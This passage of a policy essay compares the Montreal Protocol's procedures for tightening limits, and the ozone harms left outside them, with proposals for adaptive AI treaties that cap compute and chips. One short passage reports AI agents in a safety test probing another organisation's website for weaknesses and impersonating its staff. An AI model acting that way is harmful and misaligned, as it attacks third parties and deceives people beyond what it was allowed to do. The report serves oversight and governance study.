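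Scientists don't need governments to commission a study, and a few months later Reimann and colleagues published their own projection of the effect on the ozone layer. Susan Solomon, a co-author who helped explain the ozone hole in the 1980s, told MIT that feedstocks are "a bug in the system". The Ozone Secretariat's account of the main outcomes of the November 2026 meeting mentions no decision on feedstocks.

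### Dichloromethane and other short-lived gases

Dichloromethane is a solvent and paint stripper, and manufacturers also use it to make HFC-32. It lasts only about six months in the air, so most of it breaks down before reaching the stratosphere, but emissions are large enough that the rest still matters. The 2022 assessment attributed about 4% of the chlorine entering the stratosphere to short-lived gases, of which dichloromethane is the most important.

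In 2017 the atmospheric scientist Ryan Hossaini and colleagues estimated that the gas would delay Antarctic ozone recovery by about five years if its concentration stayed constant, and by 17 to 30 years if it kept growing as it had since 2004. Growth continued for a time, and another team estimated that China's emissions rose from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019. But the 17-to-30-year estimates assumed decades of growth, so they are best read as a warning.

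The parties adopted a decision on short-lived substances in 2023, and in 2024 they asked their scientific and technology panels for updated information on the most widely used ones, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. They have not limited any of these short-lived substances.

Delaying controls on dichloromethane is less dangerous than it was with CFCs, because dichloromethane breaks down much faster. If emissions stopped, less than 2% of the gas would remain in the lower atmosphere two years later, although chlorine already in the stratosphere would take several more years to leave. CFC-12 emitted during a decade of delay stays in the atmosphere for a century.

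### Methyl bromide for quarantine

When the parties added methyl bromide to the treaty in 1992, they exempted its use for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment. Exporters fumigate grain, timber and fruit with the gas to keep pests from crossing borders, and importing countries often require this.

The methyl bromide committee told delegates in July 2025 that the excluded uses consume 7,000 to 10,000 tonnes of the gas a year, and that more than 85% of it goes straight into the air after treatment. Farmers and other users have phased out about 62,000 tonnes a year of controlled uses. The excluded uses are small by comparison, but they are enough to keep the amount of the gas in the atmosphere from falling further.

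The committee distinguishes between quarantine treatment against foreign pests, which has to kill nearly every insect, and routine pre-shipment treatment against common pests, for which more alternatives are good enough. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the committee estimates that handling the two separately could save about 3,000 tonnes a year, at least 30% of the total. New Zealand has cut its emissions sharply by requiring companies to recapture the gas, and aims to bring them close to zero by 2032. China has also cut its use, while India and Pakistan have increased theirs considerably.

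The parties have required countries to report quarantine uses of methyl bromide since the Beijing Amendment of 1999, but each country still decides how much it needs. Critical uses of the chemical required yearly approval, and they fell until no country applied for any in 2025. This contrast suggests that regular review matters, but the two kinds of use aren't fully comparable. Negotiators excluded quarantine partly because a failed treatment could let a pest into a new country.

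### Old equipment and foam

Production limits don't affect CFCs that are already in refrigerators and wall insulation. In 2020 the climate scientist Megan Lickley and colleagues estimated that CFCs in old products, if nobody recovered them, could delay the closing of the ozone hole by about six years and warm the climate as much as 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would.

Engineers know how to extract and destroy these gases, but it is difficult to collect small amounts from a very large number of products. Draining a supermarket's cooling system is fairly cheap, but removing insulating foam from thousands of buildings is expensive. TEAP has estimated that a country that uses little refrigerant pays $50,000 to send a single shipment abroad for disposal.

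The Ozone Secretariat reported in October 2026 that the Multilateral Fund is helping 127 developing countries count their used or unwanted chemicals and plan how to dispose of them. The parties have also asked TEAP to estimate the global quantity of used or unwanted refrigerants and identify facilities that accept them from other countries, in a report due in 2027. These steps are sensible but late. If old products leak 4% of their remaining gas a year, waiting ten years loses a third of the gas governments could have recovered.

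Destroying everything would also be a mistake, because airlines depend on recycled halon-1301. Australia therefore argued in July 2026 against destroying any halon-1301 that companies could still reclaim.

### What HFC replacements leave behind

HFO-1234yf, now common in car air conditioners, breaks down within a couple of weeks, so it hardly warms the climate. Almost all of it becomes trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). Rain carries the acid into rivers and lakes, where no known natural process removes it at a useful rate. HFC-134a, which HFO-1234yf replaced, forms much less TFA per tonne.

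The treaty's environmental panel has long judged the risk from TFA to people and ecosystems to be low at expected concentrations. That judgement is harder to rely on because TFA persists, so concentrations will keep rising as long as people emit the substances that form it. In 2025 German authorities proposed that the European Union classify TFA as toxic to reproduction. In July 2026 TEAP said it was considering all the available evidence on toxicity, and the scientific and environmental panels are due to report on how refrigerants form TFA and on its effects. The parties have set no limits on HFOs.

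The parties may face a choice like the one they faced over HFCs, because TFA is also a by-product of replacing an earlier chemical. TEAP has fairly warned against treating every persistent fluorinated chemical like a proven toxin, but that doesn't establish how much TFA is safe. Carbon dioxide, propane and ammonia can replace HFOs in some equipment without forming TFA, although propane is flammable and ammonia is poisonous.

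### Rockets, satellites and stratospheric aerosols

Rockets release soot directly into the stratosphere, and those with solid fuel also release chlorine. The 2022 assessment estimated that the present effect on ozone is well under 0.1%. In 2025 Laura Revell and colleagues estimated that about 2,000 launches a year by 2030 would reduce global ozone by roughly 0.3%. Satellites that burn up on re-entry leave metal particles. In 2023 researchers found metals from spacecraft in about 10% of the larger sulphuric acid particles they sampled in the stratosphere, but nobody yet knows how much this affects ozone. The parties have not limited launches or re-entries.

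Some researchers have proposed spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form droplets that reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. The droplets would also provide surfaces for the reactions that activate chlorine, much as polar clouds do. The 2022 assessment estimated that spraying enough to cool the planet by 0.5°C over 20 years would thin the Antarctic ozone layer in October by nearly 60 Dobson units, bringing it close to the low levels of the 1990s. The loss would be smaller later in the century, when less chlorine remains.

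The parties adopted a decision on aerosol injection in 2023. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that in November 2025 the scientific panel told them it had better estimates of the effect on ozone. The environmental panel is studying the possible consequences. The panels are studying aerosol injection before any large deployment, whereas the first assessments of CFCs came decades after companies began selling them.

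The Protocol would be an awkward way to limit such spraying. Industry already emits tens of millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide near the ground, where it does not thin the ozone layer in this way. A useful rule would have to restrict where people release the gas rather than how much they make.

### Why some harms stay outside

These gaps may exist because the treaty is easy to extend to industries it already regulates and hard to extend to sectors with their own ministries and interests. The main alternative explanations are that the omitted harms are smaller or cost more to reduce. The table compares the main sources by multiplying their emissions by their ozone depletion potential (ODP).

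| Source | Yearly harm, in tonnes of CFC-11 | Who would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrous oxide | about 170,000 | mostly farmers |
| CFC-11, largely from old foam and equipment | 52,000 in 2019 | owners and waste handlers |
| Feedstock chemicals | about 48,000 in 2050 at current leakage rates | chemical companies |
| Dichloromethane | roughly 10,000–20,000 | chemical companies and solvent users |
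| Quarantine methyl bromide | about 3,600–5,100 | exporters and plant-health agencies |

The explanation based on sectors fits nitrous oxide. Delegates to ozone meetings mostly come from environment ministries, which have little power over fertiliser, and opponents spoke openly about farming. The explanation also fits quarantine, because plant-health agencies decide which treatments to require.

Feedstocks do not fit the explanation that the treaty is slower to control emissions from outside the industry it has regulated since 1987. The companies that leak them belong to that industry, yet the parties could not even agree to request information. The addition of methyl bromide in 1992 is also hard to explain this way, since its main users were farmers, who won generous exemptions but did not keep the chemical off the list.

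The size of the harm explains some of the other cases. Putting HFCs ahead of rocket launches is reasonable, and dichloromethane is less urgent because its effects fade quickly. But the size of the harm can't explain the treaty's handling of nitrous oxide, which does more damage than anything else in the table. Cost is a better explanation for farms and old foam. It is less convincing for feedstocks, because TEAP's original estimate came from well-run plants that leaked only about 0.5%. It is also less convincing for pre-shipment treatments that already have alternatives.

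A cap on production would not reduce emissions from most of the neglected sources, or would do so only by banning something useful. Nitrous oxide comes from soil, CFC-11 from products made long ago, and feedstock emissions from leaks. Companies made CFCs and most HFCs for sale, and could often sell a replacement. DuPont, for example, could stop making CFCs and stay in the refrigerant business. But a factory that fixes a leak has nothing new to sell except the small amount of chemical it saves.

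This explanation also has exceptions. A production cap would suit dichloromethane and quarantine methyl bromide, so the lack of a cap on them probably has more to do with their smaller harm and their users' interests. With so few cases, it is easy to find a pattern that fits after the fact.

Nitrous oxide from adipic acid plants would be a better test, because it comes from a small number of factories and is cheap to control. If governments agreed to control it but still refused to discuss farms, that would support the explanation based on sectors. If they refused to control even this, the obstacle would more likely be the treaty's difficulty with emissions that are not products.

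## Which parts of the success depended on ozone's science and industry

The treaty has done best with chemicals that a limited number of companies made for sale, so ozone may have been an easy case. When Dlal (2024) praised the treaty on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied that ozone was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because the industry was concentrated, there were very few plants and substitution was easy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists similar reasons: clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and a way of sharing the costs. A Duke University summary of the CFC story disagrees. It says that "everyone thinks solving the ozone hole was easy" but that it wasn't, which makes the case more relevant to other problems than people recognise.

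Designers of an AI treaty need to know whether ozone had a given advantage in 1987 and whether the procedures for changing limits relied on that advantage. If the procedures worked without it, AI's lack of that advantage is no reason to reject them.

### What scientists knew in 1987

Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later described to the US Senate how weak the evidence had been (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005). He said thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. The few measurements of ultraviolet-B at ground level showed it falling. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have had a natural cause.

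Forecasts of ozone loss had also changed widely. Around 1980, the US National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone layer, but its 1982 and 1983 reports cut the figure to 2–4%, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). In 1982, some members of the US delegation said they would not have banned CFC aerosols in the 1970s if they had known what they knew in 1982, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

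Maxwell and Briscoe, who think the diplomats oversimplified the story, agree with Benedick that the science of the ozone hole was unsettled when governments signed the Protocol. Their agreement is useful because Benedick has some reason to stress the uncertainty, which makes the negotiators look far-sighted.

Scientists did agree on how chlorine destroys ozone, and they knew that CFCs were building up in the air. A large international assessment published in 1986 concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses. DuPont's own scientists ran similar models that summer and got much the same result. So governments had a fairly good idea of where growth would lead, but not of how soon the damage would come or whether it had already begun.

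The adaptive procedures could start from there because research could answer the open questions quickly. Scientists flew instruments into the ozone hole, and the first results came out about two weeks after the protocol was signed. The Ozone Trends Panel presented evidence of ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere within six months.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that governments have no consensus on the risks of AI. Judging by the ozone case, that is not a good reason to delay a first agreement. I worry more about whether the evidence will come in time. Researchers can test existing models, but many of the most serious concerns are about models nobody has built yet, and experts can reasonably disagree about how far today's results apply to them.

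The ozone case also shows the danger of waiting for visible harm. Benedick points out that chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled, from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion, with no apparent effect on ozone before ozone levels collapsed. If some AI risks also have a threshold, a long record without disasters is weak evidence of safety.

### One harm on one scale

All eight chemicals on the 1987 list did the same kind of damage, so negotiators could compare them by their ozone-depleting potentials. Each country could then start with the cheapest cuts without weakening the treaty.

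This was useful, but the procedures can work without it, because the parties can set separate limits for harms that can't be added together. Methyl bromide has its own limit, so nobody has to trade it off against other chemicals, and the parties count HFCs by the warming they cause.

There is no agreed way to measure AI's possible harms on a common scale. A model might help someone break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon, or it might act against the wishes of the people running it. Drafters of AI treaties often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it is a single figure that anyone can add up. But compute is an input, more like the electricity a chemical factory uses than the ozone its products destroy. Two models trained with equal compute could differ greatly in what they can do and in how carefully their developers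 have made them safe.

The research institute Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that combines many tests into one score, which is closer to what a treaty would need. The index still measures ability rather than harm, and its underlying tests become less useful as models approach the maximum score. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, and models now saturate tests within months that were meant to last for years. The ozone parties can also revise their scale, but their revision for methyl bromide was small.

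### Chips are countable, but models can be copied

CFC production was highly concentrated. Maxwell and Briscoe report that in the mid-1970s DuPont alone had more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Almost all production was still in industrialised countries in 1987.

The procedures clearly depend on having a measurable quantity, because every limit is a percentage of a past amount. Nitrous oxide from fields shows how hard it is to apply them without one. Having few producers is less important, because the parties kept tightening limits after CFC production spread to developing countries. However, the illegal CFC-11 in China showed that small producers are harder to monitor.

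As with CFCs, a few companies design and make the most advanced AI chips, and outsiders can estimate how many they sell. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Broadcom had shipped roughly 800,000 of the chips called TPUs in the third quarter, with the combined computing power of 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of AI chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. People also smuggled CFCs, but the phase-out still succeeded.

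The model itself, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run the model. In the earlier equation for a gas in the air, the stock of CFC-12 falls by B/T each year once emissions stop, which is slow because T is about 100 years. For weights that a company has published, T is in effect infinite, so no adjustment to a treaty could recall them, though a treaty could still stop later releases.

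Old models become easier to run over time, though they also become less important as better ones appear. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less. Governments might therefore have about a year in which, by controlling large data centres, they can also control who uses a given level of ability.

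Another reply to Dlal argued that AI is concentrated too, with a handful of leading laboratories "all in the same country", so pausing them for a while would be fairly easy. A handful is about right for the most advanced models, but the laboratories are not all in one country, at least judging by the ranking that Stanford HAI cites, in which people compare models' answers and vote. In March 2026 its top tier included the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, along with four American companies.

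### Did the substitutes come before the limits?

People who think the ozone problem was easy to solve often say that the chemical companies already had replacements. *Lost in Ozone Again*, a 2011 blog post, argues that the Senate would never have approved the treaty unanimously if refrigeration had been at stake. It calls the idea that substitutes appeared only in response to the law "utter fantasy."

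Edward Parson, the historian of the ozone regime, argues almost the reverse in Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026). He says that alternatives "were not known and ready to go", and that the threat of deep cuts led producers and users to develop them. He wants governments to use the same approach on oil, gas and coal.

DuPont's record supports parts of both accounts. Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed company officials, give roughly this sequence:

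- By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several replacements, but all were too toxic or too expensive.
- In the early 1980s the forecasts of ozone loss shrank and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding the research.
- In 1986, after the discovery of the hole, the company expected strict American regulation. It came out in favour of an international limit that September, and the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years.
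- In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

DuPont introduced its first HFC refrigerant blends later still, in 1991, and was making eight of them by the end of 1994, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*.

Chemists knew of promising molecules before the treaty, but most of the finished products were not yet on sale. Senators could approve the treaty without them, as they did on 14 March 1988, ten days before DuPont's announcement. It required a halving of CFCs by mid-1998, which gave companies a decade, and other countries could make much of the cut by giving up CFC aerosols, as Americans already had.

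DuPont needed the limit because it expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12, and no customer would pay that while CFCs were legal. The increase would barely change the price of the final product, however. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 of CFC, a tenfold increase would add $18. CFCs had also become barely profitable since the American aerosol ban, whereas the replacements would be hard to make and would face less competition. European officials suspected that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret.

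Greenpeace's *Du Pont* accuses the company of planning all along to dominate the replacement market. DuPont did have a financial motive, but its plan seems to have been less complete than that, since it had abandoned research on replacements a few years before. It also misjudged its customers, expecting electronics firms to wait for a new solvent to replace CFC-113. Many switched instead to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

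Parson goes too far in calling the easy-substitutes story "almost entirely wrong", because DuPont would have been less likely to support limits if it had known of no possible substitutes. But he is right that the limits came before substitutes were on sale, and that order is what matters for an adaptive treaty. The parties could set a limit first, provided companies had a realistic chance of producing substitutes by the deadline and someone expected to make money from them.

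AI has no obvious counterpart to HFCs. One candidate is a model that does the same work as a riskier one but has passed strict safety tests. Another is a narrow system that can design drugs, for example, but do little else. If customers would pay more for these once riskier models were illegal, some companies might favour a limit, as DuPont did. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a worldwide moratorium on unauthorised advanced models, cites the move from CFCs to "safer" HFCs as a precedent. HFCs were safer for ozone, but they later had to be phased down too, so a substitute for a risky model would need to be checked for other dangers as well as the one that prompted the switch.

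Much more money is also at stake in AI. Maxwell and Briscoe describe CFCs as a billion-dollar-a-year product, and DuPont had many other products. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Even allowing for inflation, a company spending that much on its main product has far more reason to resist a limit on it than DuPont had to resist limits on CFCs.

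### Measurements that nobody has to volunteer

Scientists had been measuring CFCs in the air since the early 1970s and ozone for much longer, so the parties never depended entirely on what governments and companies told them. But the measurements were not always used well. Benedick recalls that US and Japanese satellites had recorded the extremely low ozone over Antarctica, but their computers were programmed to reject readings that far outside the expected range. A British team using balloons published the finding first, after hesitating because the numbers seemed too extreme to be true.

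The adaptive procedures relied on these measurements more for judging whether the limits were strict enough than for checking whether countries reported honestly. Evidence about the ozone layer showed that the 1987 limits were too weak, and without it the parties would have had little reason to tighten them in 1990. Air samples exposed the illegal CFC-11 in 2018, after the parties had made all their major adjustments.

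Outsiders can already observe some of the inputs to AI. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But this is a bottom-up estimate, like counting factories. AI has no top-down equivalent of sampling the atmosphere, because the effects of different models don't mix in one place where anyone can measure them.

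Some misbehaviour leaves traces outside the company responsible. In October 2026, AI agents in a safety test run by the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI was able to publish its own account of the incident, much as a measuring station records a neighbour's emissions. But an agent that never left its developer's network would leave no record outside it, and a government that wanted to know how a company used its best model internally would have to get access or rely on what the company reported.

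### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein makes the best-known argument that national interest, more than treaty design, explains Montreal's success. He relies on US Environmental Protection Agency estimates from the time, which compare no controls with American action alone and with the full treaty. Monetary figures are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
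|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer, including more than five million American deaths from it by 2165. On these figures, the United States would have gained 65 times what it spent even if no other country had joined. Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each country does better by not acting, whatever the others do. The United States was in a far better position than the country in the earlier example of Barrett's argument, which paid 5 to cut its emissions and got back only 1.

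The bottom row shows why it still wanted a treaty. Acting alone would have helped for a while, but by 2100 growing emissions elsewhere would have cancelled almost all of the effect.

Estimates that run to 2165 depend heavily on assumptions, particularly about how much weight to give people not yet born. Daniel Magraw, responding to the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable. The history also fits the argument imperfectly. The United States had backed international limits on aerosols since 1983, so the analysis did not create its policy. But it helped settle a fight inside the Reagan administration in 1987, when the president's economic advisers found that the benefits far outweighed the costs. European governments opposed deep cuts until after the treaty was signed, although their citizens were also at risk of skin cancer. Governments evidently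 counted the interests of companies such as Britain's ICI, which had no substitutes ready, as part of the national interest.

Commercial rivalry nearly blocked the agreement. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the main control article for the United States, describes the dispute in an oral history published by ADST, which collects diplomats' recollections. The European Community wanted to limit only production. It exported about 40% of what it made, so it could have met the limit by cutting exports while its own users used as much as before. The Americans wanted to limit consumption. Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission agreed that the only solution was to limit both. Neither could propose this under his instructions, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it.

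Clever drafting could solve that problem because the rivalry was over market share. AI is also a source of military and economic power, and a country may fear falling behind more than it values the product. An example shows the difference. Suppose two countries can each build a risky system that brings its builder a gain of 10 and causes expected harm of 12 to each country. A country that builds the system loses 2 on balance, whatever the other does. The United States was in a similar position on CFCs.

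Suppose a country also loses 3 if it holds back while its rival builds. If the rival holds back, building still leaves a country 2 worse off. But if the rival builds, a country that also builds gets 10 − 24 = −14, and one that holds back gets −12 − 3 = −15. So each country prefers restraint only if it expects restraint from the other. A treaty could still work, but it would depend on each side's ability to verify what the other was doing, which the United States hardly needed in 1987.

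If governments think the harm to themselves is much smaller than 12, even that result disappears, and the countries are in a true prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement about AI treaties is about how large that harm is. Opinions can shift, as the European Community's did between 1987 and 1990. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) found early signs that Chinese leaders recognised global security risks from advanced AI and might be interested in international approaches, though it was too early to tell how they would respond to specific proposals. The gap in computing capacity makes such proposals harder to accept, because a country that is behind may see a worldwide cap as a way to keep it behind. Developing countries had a similar complaint about CFCs, and donors responded by agreeing to later deadlines and providing money, but it is hard to imagine the United States offering China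 extra years to catch up.

### A yearly meeting and a 13-fold fall in cost

Speed is the easiest difference to measure. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75% on one test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under eighteen months.

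The table applies the 13-fold rate to the ozone treaty's timetable.

| Period in the ozone treaty | Length | Fall in the cost of a given score |
|---|---|---|
| Default minimum to change a limit | 1 year | 13-fold |
| Typical time from proposal to binding limit | 14 months | 20-fold |
| Same, if a proposal just misses the yearly deadline | 2 years | 170-fold |
| Gap between full assessments | 4 years | 29,000-fold |

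The last figure is too high for any single level of ability, because costs fall more slowly over time. Roodman and Bye find that costs drop 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall a year and cites earlier estimates ranging from 3.23-fold on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. Even at 3.23-fold a year, costs would fall more than 100-fold in the four years between assessments. CFC production was growing by several percent a year in the mid-1980s. At 5% a year, it would have grown by 22% over the same interval.

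These figures measure the cost of running a model, not of training one, so they don't show how fast a cap on training compute would go out of date. But they show that even if only a few companies can afford to offer an ability widely when experts begin an assessment, that ability may become cheap before governments act on the assessment. Roodman and Bye also acknowledge that a test score is an imperfect guide to useful work.

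Progress among the most capable models looks less dramatic but is still quick by treaty standards. The leading score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models that don't reason this way improved by 6 points a year. At the faster rate, the leading score would rise by about 16 points in fourteen months, more than the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 and its much stronger o3 of April 2025.

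Governments chose the ozone treaty's waiting periods and could choose shorter ones. The six months' notice and the yearly meeting suited gases that last for decades. It is harder to speed up agreement among nearly 200 governments, or the work of the expert panels, whose members are volunteers and need time to argue.

### Sorting the conditions

The table sorts the conditions by whether the parties tightened, or could have tightened, their limits without them. Several entries split a condition in two, because the ozone record supports only half of the usual claim. These are judgements based on a single treaty, and the line between "needed" and "helpful" is the least certain part, especially for national interest. A determined United States may have been indispensable in 1987, even though later changes depended on it less.

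| Condition | Did ozone have it in 1987? | Role in adapting the limits | Does AI have it in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something countable to limit | Yes | Needed | Yes for chips, no for copied models |
| Independent evidence of harm | Yes, though disputed | Needed | In part |
| A realistic prospect of substitutes | Yes | Needed | Unclear |
| Change slow enough for yearly decisions | Yes | Needed | No |
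| One scale for the harm | Yes | Helpful | No |
| Few producers | Yes | Helpful | Yes for the most advanced models |
| An outside check on countries' reports | Yes, but little used until 2018 | Helpful | For large data centres, not for how companies use them |
| A leading state that gains by acting alone | Yes | Helpful | Disputed |
| Settled science | No | Not needed | No |
| Substitutes already on sale | Only for some uses, such as aerosols | Not needed | Unclear |

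## Which procedures an AI treaty could adopt

Several groups have drafted AI treaties or parts of them, and most expect the limits to change as the technology does. They disagree about who should change the limits and how many governments must agree.

### How the existing texts would change

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used, and require advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By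 mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the upper threshold. The paper describes both thresholds as guesses that need more study.

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A technical body would propose changes to the cap, and either Council member could veto them. If waiting would be a security risk, the body's director-general could change the cap at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The Council could also amend the treaty itself, with immediate effect. Other parties could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote.

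Under this draft, two governments could rewrite every party's obligations. That goes well beyond the ozone treaty, where only the limits on listed chemicals change without ratification. A party that objected could leave the AI treaty with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its larger clusters of AI chips.

Scher and colleagues also suggest that their draft could include something like the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for technical changes, which is lighter than its procedure for amendments. Under the convention, an amendment needs a special conference at which no party votes against it, followed by ratification. A technical change needs a recommendation from the convention's executive council and takes effect if no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the conference of all parties decides. In November 2019, the parties used this procedure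 to add the Novichok nerve agents to the convention's lists, twenty months after a Novichok attack in Salisbury, England. The change took effect in June 2020.

Under the ozone treaty, adding a chemical requires an amendment. The chemical weapons treaty can use a simpler procedure to add chemicals to its lists because it already bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. The lists mainly determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors must check, so adding to them does not widen the ban.

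In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) recommend a "conditional" treaty that would permit training above a compute threshold if the model passed audits. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would carry out some of the audits, and states would have to pause any project that the institutes judged too risky. The institutes would also set and revise the threshold. They could do this quickly, but the proposal has no voting rule for when they disagree. When the paper was written, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

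Existing proposals differ widely on timing. One draft treaty would have governments meet at least once a year to review the threshold, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months.

In *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip is doing or block forbidden uses. Governments would have to agree on which chips need the processor, and the paper expects them to renegotiate that threshold continually, because nothing technical would stop a country with its own chip factories from leaving the processor out. The rules inside the chips are easier to update than the threshold, since a chip could stop working if its owner did not install the latest version.

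The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is the only one of these texts that governments have adopted. It sets broad duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but no numerical limits that could be adjusted. An amendment needs approval from the Council's Committee of Ministers and takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so one slow parliament can delay a change for everyone. The ozone amendments took effect after about twenty ratifications, but only for the countries that had ratified them.

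### When should a limit end?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) studies the opposite problem of how governments would relax a cap once it had served its purpose. Its survey includes nuclear, biological, naval and climate agreements as well as the two ozone treaties. None of the surveyed treaties sets out criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly specify how a single state may leave.

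Finke calls a test that must be met before the cap rises a "relaxation condition", and rates several candidates:

| Condition for raising the cap | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Has precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the cap is permanent) | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events cited by a party | Low | Low | High | Medium |
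| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Finke gives most weight to the first column, which favours progress in safety and preparedness, but nobody yet knows how to define enough progress. Finke therefore recommends a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would propose conditions that address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke's model is the Vienna Convention, which left CFC limits to a later protocol, but an AI treaty would set the limits first and the parties would later work out how to relax them.

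A party could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose this period because the fastest-built large AI data centre took about four months, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

The weak point is deadlock. An extension requires agreement, so a party that wanted the cap to end could apparently just reject every proposal for five years. The 1987 ozone treaty had the opposite default, since its halving of CFCs would take effect unless a large majority voted against it. Five years may also be too short. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

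### Adjusting a cap without ratification

None of these drafts copies the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure, so the AI versions of ozone procedures described below are inferences from the ozone record unless a source is named.

An AI treaty could list the quantities it limits in an annex, such as training compute and the number of chips that anyone may connect without supervision. The parties could then change those limits by vote after an expert report, and the change would bind all of them. This would give ordinary members a say, which they lack under Scher and colleagues' draft. It would also supply the voting rule missing from the conditional treaty.

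The ozone parties need a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. For AI, the obvious groups are the few states with most of the world's AI computing capacity and everyone else. If the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. If the European Union joined them, two of the three would be enough, so neither the United States nor China could block a decision alone.

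Neither is likely to accept that. Aarne and Petrie, discussing votes on rules for chips, expect major states to demand a veto, because the others could otherwise restrict the chips or models that one state relies on. The ozone parties could accept majority voting partly because refrigerants matter little to military power, and even they appear never to have outvoted any party on an adjustment. A fast procedure may be possible only if two or three states have a veto. It would still be useful, because the remaining members would not each have to ratify every change.

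### A compute cap overtaken by events

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP from January 2028 and copies the Montreal Protocol's timetable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. In April 2029, fifteen months after the cap began, the treaty's expert panel reports that a training run of about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP now produces a model as dangerous as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP when the cap began.

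A party proposes a lower cap that month. The parties adopt it in November, and it binds all of them around June 2030, fourteen months after the proposal. By then the compute needed has fallen by a further factor of

3^(14/12) ≈ 3.6

to about 7 × 10²² FLOP. If the parties had simply adopted the panel's figure, the new cap would be 3.6 times too high on its first day.

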